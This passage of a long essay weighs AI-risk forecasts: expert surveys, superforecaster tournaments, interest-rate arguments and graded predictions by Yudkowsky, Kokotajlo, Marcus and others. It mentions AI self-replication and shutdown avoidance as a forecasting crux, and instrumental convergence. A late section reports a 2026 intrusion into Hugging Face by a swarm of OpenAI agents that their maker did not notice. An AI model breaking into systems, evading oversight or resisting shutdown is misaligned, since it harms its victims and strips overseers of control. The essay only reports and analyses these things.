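AI Impacts replies that about 95% of people who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to be activists. Their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the figure, though it doesn't show what the majority who didn't respond think.

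A rough calculation shows how much non-response could matter. In the 2024 survey 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. Suppose such people were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share of the field would be

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49*k*).

The share is 34% if *k* is 2 and 26% if *k* is 3. So even with a strong bias, a sizeable minority of the researchers AI Impacts invited would hold this view. There are also biases in the other direction. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

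Respondents' answers varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% may also be less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when only a small group switches from 5% to 10%.

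Researchers who worry about AI don't necessarily want it to slow down. Asked what pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. More of them were seriously concerned about deepfakes and other false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still name misinformation first, because it is happening now.

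AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute both depend on donors with ties to the community, so insiders paid for much of the best evidence about outsiders. AI Impacts says it has no need to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. That is not very reassuring, since the money is easy to find partly because those donors want the subject studied. Its practice of asking each question in several ways is a better defence, because it exposed the 56-year gap, which a survey designed to please donors would have hidden.

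### Superforecasters against experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, where the two groups had to explain their reasoning to each other. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts one last time.

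Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, it rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting what others in the tournament would say. This gives participants a reason to understand the opposing side, but it can't reward anyone for being right when everybody else is wrong.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion, with payments for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and the experts gave 20%.

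These experts were a poor sample of outsiders, since about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the tournament partly compared the community with people who had good forecasting records, and the superforecasters estimated the danger to be about eight times smaller than the experts did. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here, because superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-range questions.

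The superforecasters also expected AGI to take decades. They put the chance of it at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The test for whether AGI had arrived was whether Nick Bostrom would say that it existed.

### Looking for the crux

To find out why the two sides disagreed, in April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the eleven "concerned" participants and 0.12% among the eleven sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the findings, which they published in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

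The concerned participants typically spent about 31 hours on the project, reading, arguing online and talking to experts, and the sceptical superforecasters spent about 80. Both groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

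Neither side had moved far by the end. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. A finding can change both sides' estimates without bringing them closer. Suppose an AI passed METR's test, and a worried expert's estimate of the risk rose from 20% to 25% while a sceptic's rose from 0.1% to 1%. The gap would grow from about 20 points to 24.

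Dylan Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the study, argued that a lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because so much exposure to new information and contrary opinions would then have changed people's views more. The two sides had similar expectations for the period up to 2030, but disagreed about the rest of the century and about how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. The sceptics expected change to be slower and people to respond to danger as it appeared.

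The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics also thought an AI disaster was possible. Much of the gap before 2100 was about speed, so it was partly a disagreement about timelines.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so these figures can't represent experts or forecasters in general. But it did pass outside review, unlike many of the community's forecasts. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a version of the study, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

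### The dates in 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of the institute's standing panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. In July the AGI questions on Metaculus showed much earlier dates:

| Forecasters | What must happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
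| Panel's experts | Most of the panel agree that a commercial AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
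| Metaculus, "first general AI" | One system passes a long Turing test, answers hard exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

The panel's definition also requires the AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each of those jobs and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Because the two forecasts use different definitions, neither date can be used to correct the other. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be a mediocre hospital manager, and one that met the panel's definition could be unable to build the model car, because the panel left out physical work.

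The panel's dates also come with a condition that newspapers tend to drop. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the median only for the cases in which it does. The year by which the overall chance reaches 50% is the year by which the conditional chance reaches

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.

The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year is about 2057. The same arithmetic gives a 20% chance by 2039. Both dates are approximate because the calculation combines medians. A 20% chance within thirteen years is much more worrying than "2050" suggests, and it would justify the hypothetical $10 billion programme several times over.

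The panel question is about what its members will agree on, so an expert who thinks AGI will come in 2040 but expects colleagues to argue about it for years should give a later date. Similar wording led to an error in an earlier survey, where the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the institute presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario. titotal and others noticed the error, and a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting it.

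Estimates of catastrophe vary just as much with the definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause, or a million deaths. The estimates are therefore less alarming than they sound next to the tournament's 3%.

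Metaculus is only partly outside the community, because it is popular with rationalists and effective altruists and Open Philanthropy has given it money. Its users may expect AGI early because they follow AI closely or because they adopt the community's views.

### What investors expect

Investors have a reason to care about AGI even if they have never heard of LessWrong. In "AGI and the EMH", a January 2023 essay that later won a first prize from Open Philanthropy, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that they did not expect it soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.)

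They looked at real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders would demand more to part with their money. A standard formula puts the real rate at roughly

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, *g* at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, it would be 11%. If instead AI brought a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. Even if the rapid growth began only halfway through the life of a thirty-year bond, the average rate would be about 7%.

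When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay, thirty-year American government bonds paid about 1.5% after inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was not close or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, people who expected transformative AI soon could profit by betting that long-term rates would rise.

This argument has the advantage of applying whether AI turns out very well or very badly. But it works only if some investors have thought seriously about AGI, have enough money to move one of the largest markets in the world, and are patient enough to lose money on the bet for years. Interest rates also respond to government debt, inflation and central banks, so a later rise would not prove that investors had changed their minds about AGI. And people who fear that AI will take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.

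In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these problems by studying how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple theory, investors had become less inclined to expect either explosive growth or extinction, while most forecasters drew the opposite conclusion from the same releases.

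In August 2026, Tyler Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* why people who expect disaster do not bet against the stock market, for example by buying puts. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market falls. Cowen was unimpressed when people pointed to the shares they own, because those shares earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. To anyone who said markets were bad at pricing remote risks, he replied that this was all the more reason to buy puts. He suspected that deep down the doomers did not quite believe their own forecasts.

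Nobody can spend the winnings after extinction, but Cowen's challenge still applies to someone who expects a crisis first, with time to sell. Suppose a person sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and thinks that in half of those cases the market would crash early enough for the money to be useful. If one-year puts cost $1,000, the person would expect to spend about $9,000 on them over the decade, for a 10% chance of collecting. Ignoring payouts from ordinary crashes, the puts would have to pay about ninety times their annual cost to break even. Some do pay that much in a very bad crash, so buying them isn't silly, but a person who declines may still sincerely believe the 20% forecast.

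AI could also push share prices up sharply for years before anything goes wrong, which would ruin anyone who had bet against them early. A loan better suits someone who expects AI to end the world, since the borrower has the money now and repays it only if the world survives. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan worked this way, with Caplan paying him at the start.

### Ignorance or self-selection

People in the community often say that outsiders expect AGI to arrive late, or worry too little, because they have not studied the question. Outsiders reply that only people who already find the idea convincing bother to study it.

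Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts offers some support for the first explanation. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about safety concepts tended to be the least concerned. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, so the pattern fits both explanations. The AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, which suggests unfamiliarity does not by itself make people less concerned.

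In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics who typically spent about 80 hours on the project still put the risk below 1%. That counts against the idea that outsiders would change their minds about the risk if they knew the arguments. Outsiders may still know too little about how fast the technology is improving.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The best model could then complete 1.5-hour tasks at that reliability, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. Even at METR's slow rate of seven months per doubling, that would take about 17 months, until September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over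 three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours the experts had expected by the end of the year.

Outsiders who follow AI have also moved closer to the community's timelines. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 21%. In 2026 they gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions differ, and the 2026 one looks harder to meet than the 2022 one, which depended on Bostrom saying that AGI existed. Self-selection can't easily explain this change, because these people had their forecasting records before anyone asked them about AI.

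The second explanation fits the risk estimates better. The AI experts who gave extinction a 3% chance came disproportionately from effective altruist circles. No study has taken a random group of researchers, taught them the arguments and recorded how their estimates changed. Such a study would distinguish between the two explanations far better than another survey of people who have already made up their minds.

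## Whose predictions about AI came true

When insiders and outsiders disagree about the future, their past predictions can help a reader decide whom to trust. Since 2020, people who expected language models to keep improving quickly have been more accurate than those who expected them to stall. But Yudkowsky had earlier given dates for far more dramatic events that never happened, and sceptics were right that AI agents would fall short of their makers' promises in 2025. Few people on either side gave probabilities, so most of their predictions are hard to score.

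### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters call the squared penalty described earlier the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *x* of 1 or 0, it is

score = (*p* − *x*)².

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 5% to an event that then happens scores 0.95², or about 0.90. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 over many questions would have done better to say 50% every time.

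Squaring the gap rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the penalty they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who privately believes 20% but announces 60% to get attention doubles their expected penalty, from 0.16 to 0.32.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five fields, including mathematics and video, with two tasks in each. The forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

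Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another perfectly calibrated forecaster, who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, scores 0.09.

A single event cannot show that a probability was right, and AGI will arrive at most once. Suppose it arrives in 2029, after one person gave that a 20% chance and another gave it 60%. Both thought it possible, and the result favours the second forecast by only three to one. It takes about a hundred predictions to reliably tell whether a forecaster who says 10% should have said 20%, because about 10 would come true, give or take 3, if 10% were right, and about 20, give or take 4, if 20% were.

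### Which predictions to count

Anyone can make a public figure seem prescient or foolish by choosing which sentences to quote. One way to guard against this is to decide which predictions count before checking how they turned out. A reasonable rule is to count a prediction only if its author published it before the outcome was known and tied it to a date or a particular model, and to count every such prediction in the same document, including the dull ones. Much of what the two sides quote against each other doesn't meet this standard.

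The difficulty of predictions matters as well as the number that come true. The State of AI Report is a yearly review run by an investor. Its *Predictions* (2026) lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses for 2018 to 2024, a hit rate of 53%. Most of these forecasts were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover within a year, so that rate was harder to achieve than it would be on coin tosses. Someone could have had a much higher hit rate, without telling readers anything, by always predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

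### Yudkowsky's early dates

After Yudkowsky had begun to write as if AI were almost certain to kill everyone, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel wanted newcomers to stop giving Yudkowsky's probabilities more weight than those of other clever people who had studied the subject for years.

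Two of the predictions Garfinkel collected had dates and were clearly wrong. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also working on a new programming language, Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel thought that little of this work had proved useful to anyone building AI.

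A third claim, from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, was about how AGI would come about and gave no date. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought he was underrating the importance of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Progress since then has looked much more like what Hanson described, with large companies spending billions on chips and data. The debate is not formally settled, because nobody has built AGI yet.

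Garfinkel's other examples are mostly disagreements about how strong an argument was. For instance, he thought Yudkowsky's reasons in the early 2010s did not justify a 50% chance of doom. He may be right, but nobody can check that judgment against what later happened.

Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something. Yudkowsky has publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2003, including both of the failed forecasts that gave dates. Garfinkel replied that twenty is not all that young, and that the nanotechnology forecast resembled Yudkowsky's current one because both were unusually confident predictions of doom from a new technology.

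In the discussion that followed, one reader agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people should correct for that and still give a lot of weight to his general picture of the world. Another replied that having original ideas does not make someone's probabilities more reliable. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. Garfinkel's examples show that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong, but they cannot show how often, because Garfinkel only picked cases where he was.

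Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, did better in a later disagreement with Paul Christiano about whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In early 2022 Christiano recorded his own estimate as about 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so both forecasts have poor Brier scores (0 is perfect), with 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 or lower for Yudkowsky.

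### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Four years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a shorter story of the same kind, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote his best guess about 2022, assumed it had come true, then did the same for 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had turned out better.

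*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) comes close to the rule above, because its author tried to list every meaningful prediction for 2022 to 2024 and graded them all:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The bottom row adds up the yearly figures; the post misprinted two of its own totals.) Just over half the predictions were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Each prediction also got a difficulty rating, from 1 for something generally known in 2021 to 5 for something with no trend to extrapolate, and every clear miss was rated at least 3. One of the most impressive correct predictions was that by 2023 companies would earn back the cost of training their models within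 about a year.

A vague prediction can get opposite grades. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger" than the previous year's models, and the grader listed this among his best predictions. Collier (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counted it as a mistake because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

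He predicted that in 2025 companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, in what he called bureaucracies, where several AI systems call on one another and check one another's work. Companies now build agents in roughly this way. He expected models to write notes to themselves as they worked, as the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 did. He also expected safety researchers to set traps to tempt AIs into treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. He wrote that AI assistants would finally become useful for serious work in 2026, which Collier thought was exactly right.

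Kokotajlo was much less accurate about society. In his story, AI-written propaganda transforms politics, and by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, including a Christian one started by Mormons with its own email and payment systems. Nothing like that has happened, though he thinks some of the propaganda may be going unnoticed. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also referred in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won.

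Some of the technical details were wrong too. He thought AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing it well in 2022. He also thought training on games would lead to useful agents, but companies trained their agents mainly on programming, mathematics and web research.

Collier suggested that people with early timelines underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that he had expected no effect on economic growth by 2026 and had, if anything, underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He also pointed out that he had not predicted self-driving cars. But by 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, so leaving them out was a mistake, though one that suggests he did not always expect physical changes too soon.

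Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing several exceptions. Its author, Scott Alexander, was promoting a scenario he had helped Kokotajlo write, and 19 out of 35 is a more sober summary. That is still impressive for a story most readers in 2021 would have found far-fetched. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked whether the best-informed people at the time would have considered it a rather boring default. If so, Kokotajlo personally deserves less of the credit, and the small circle that followed language models closely in 2021 deserves more.

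Collier asked him how much this record should increase her confidence in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He thought he had been lucky to get the exact years right. The earlier story covered the steps from programs that predict text to chatbots and then to agents, and a careful person could predict each step from the one before. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but depends on many more technical changes, including AI that automates its own development. When its authors graded its first year, they found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted.

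### Marcus, Pinker and LeCun

Gary Marcus has made more checkable predictions than most sceptics. In January 2020 he published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Later that year he and Ernest Davis did the same with GPT-3. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus admitted that finding such failures was his "shtick" and Davis's.

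In 2022 Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that larger models would stop making mistakes of this kind. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved all 15 problems tested from Marcus's lists. Marcus had warned against testing models on published questions, because the answers are probably in their training data. One reader reworded a couple of the problems and GPT-4 still solved them, which is reassuring but a very small check.

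In at least one case, Alexander was right that AI would improve but too optimistic about how quickly. He expected that the image generator DALL-E would stop getting confused by complicated requests with "a few months of future research". He then bet a reader called Vitor that image models would master such requests by June 2025. He claimed victory too early in 2022 and won the bet in 2025, so the problem took nearly three years to solve.

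Marcus can fairly say that his argument never rested entirely on particular questions. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes him accepting that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but seeing no reason to think the underlying problem would go away. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had portrayed him as saying that failures on such examples "prove" purely statistical AI is a dead end.

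A claim about an underlying problem is hard to test if the examples can always change. A commenter on the GPT-4 test suggested that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark from it that they fail year after year. Another defended the sceptics' habit of finding new failures, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence, so people can reasonably say that a model isn't AGI yet as long as it lacks some important human ability.

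Marcus has a better record on his dated predictions. In *Review of past predictions* (2025), he said with high confidence that AGI would not arrive that year. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus also expected no system to manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about what AI could do by 2027. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

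If "high confidence" means about 95%, a calibrated forecaster would expect to get about sixteen out of seventeen predictions right. But Marcus graded the predictions himself, and several of them were that something unlikely would not happen within a year. He had earlier claimed seven out of seven for 2024 and asked a critic to check. The critic proposed reversing each prediction and asking which version fitted the year better. For example, the reverse of "seven to ten models as good as GPT-4" is "fewer than seven or more than ten".

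A prediction can help us compare two forecasters only if they disagree about it. The absence of AGI in 2025 favors Marcus over Musk, but not over Kokotajlo or Lifland, whose median forecasts were years later. Marcus also predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. If he is right, that will count modestly against forecasters who gave those years a substantial chance, and hardly at all against Karnofsky.

Marcus has also said that many people would now agree that simply scaling up models brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising through September 2026 without slowing, but it combines all improvements and cannot show how much came from larger models. In September 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thought Jacob Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon but found Coxon's account of the leading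 companies plausible and disturbing. Marcus therefore disagrees with the community largely about timing.

Pinker's record is harder to judge because he gave few dates. Alexander accuses him of doubting that the models would become much more intelligent at the time of GPT-2, and again with GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models solved such puzzles easily. But whether improvement has been exponential depends on the measure. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, while Epoch's index has risen in something closer to a straight line.

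Pinker, who has admitted that he underestimated language models, also did not expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release them had come from the group that warned about the danger. Nothing that has happened so far could show whether he is right to dismiss the doom scenarios.

One of LeCun's predictions clearly failed. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains something so obvious. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. LeCun had meant the example to illustrate how little text reveals about the physical world, and a model that can answer such questions may still be very bad at physical tasks. He still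 holds his main view, that language models will not lead to human-level AI. Nobody can judge that view until someone builds such an AI or the approach clearly stalls.

People who expected more of AI made many mistakes as well. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects forecasts and judges them, includes one that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2%. Early that year Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that no such revolution happened outside programming, and describes an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Sceptics were right about 2025, but if Kokotajlo and Collier are right that useful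 assistants arrived in 2026, Benioff's mistake was partly one of timing.

### Scored forecasts from groups

A planned forecasting exercise avoids much of the argument over quotations, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on several benchmarks by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

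The persuasion tournament of 2022 produced a similar pattern. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions. In the table, the Brier score in brackets treats each result as a yes-or-no event:

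| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (0.82) | 21.4% (0.62) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (0.86) | 25% (0.56) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% (0.64) | 43.5% (0.32) |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.84) |

The scores average 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Anyone who had said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The four failures are not independent, however, because language models improved faster than expected, which affected every row.

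Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

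Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasters such as METR and Epoch AI, who start from a trend, though the questions covered only about three years and many concerned things that change slowly.

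The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various long-term dangers and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The tournament therefore doesn't show that either worried or unworried people forecast better. The experts, who gave higher estimates of AI risk, did come closer on the four AI results, but four related results are too few to settle the matter. The scores cover only near-term questions, and because these include hydrogen prices, overall accuracy may indicate little about anyone's judgement of AI.

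More recent forecasts have the same fault. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its standing panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. These experts already had several years of surprises to learn from. The finding is a good reason to move their benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move their date for AGI, because they may expect most of the delay to come from abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

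### The attack on Hugging Face

When a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many people saw it as confirmation of old warnings. The break-in does match some of them, including the warning Singal recalled about harm without malice and Bostrom's warning about systems with narrow aims. It also matches warnings that AI systems may cooperate in ways their makers did not foresee and may not notice.

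The 2026 attack looks less like the detailed stories. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured one program in a basement, whereas the attack involved many agents running on a large company's computers. Kokotajlo did foresee groups of AI systems working together. But in his account of 2024, AIs that pursued the wrong goals did so in obvious ways, and people quickly spotted and corrected the problem, whereas OpenAI learned of the 2026 attack from its victim.

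The attack did not test the warnings that matter most for p(doom). The agents were not superintelligent, they did not cause an intelligence explosion, and people were able to stop them. The attack is therefore not direct evidence of whether a much more capable system would defeat every attempt to control it. It also provides little evidence of when AGI will come, since a group of agents can break into a website long before any one of them can do most intellectual work.

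How much the attack should change anyone's mind depends on who had expected something like it. If a worried forecaster in 2022 would have given an 80% chance of such an incident within five years, and a sceptic 40%, the attack would favour the worried forecaster by two to one. These numbers are invented, because hardly anyone wrote down a probability beforehand. Pinker now counts agents without proper constraints among the real dangers, but he wrote that in September 2026, after the attack, so it doesn't count as a prediction. The attack counts most against the belief that AI agents would do only what their operators wanted.

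### How far a good record carries

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting when AGI will arrive. To extend a benchmark trend, a forecaster needs to know how fast models are improving. To date AGI, they also need to judge which abilities benchmarks miss, and to predict its economic effects, they need to understand how firms, unions and governments behave. For example, Kokotajlo used the same method throughout his 2021 story, but his predictions about language models were much more accurate than those about propaganda or chip factories.

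Extinction is even further removed from what benchmarks measure. Talking Points Memo credits Marcus with the point that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it would begin. A record of predicting progress in language models doesn't show whether someone understands how epidemics spread or how armies control their weapons.

Some forecasting exercises now look beyond test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey on 2025. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks for AI research, and the rest covered real-world matters such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether the same people predicted both well.

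The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, both groups will have forecast badly, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83. Otherwise their scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and they will have learned little about which probability was better.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to compare, because nobody could score them after an extinction and survival is only weak evidence against the higher forecasts. If one person gives a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next five years and another gives 0.1%, survival favours the lower forecast by 0.999 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. If they repeated those forecasts for ten such periods and everybody survived all fifty years, the record would still favour the lower forecast by less than two to one.
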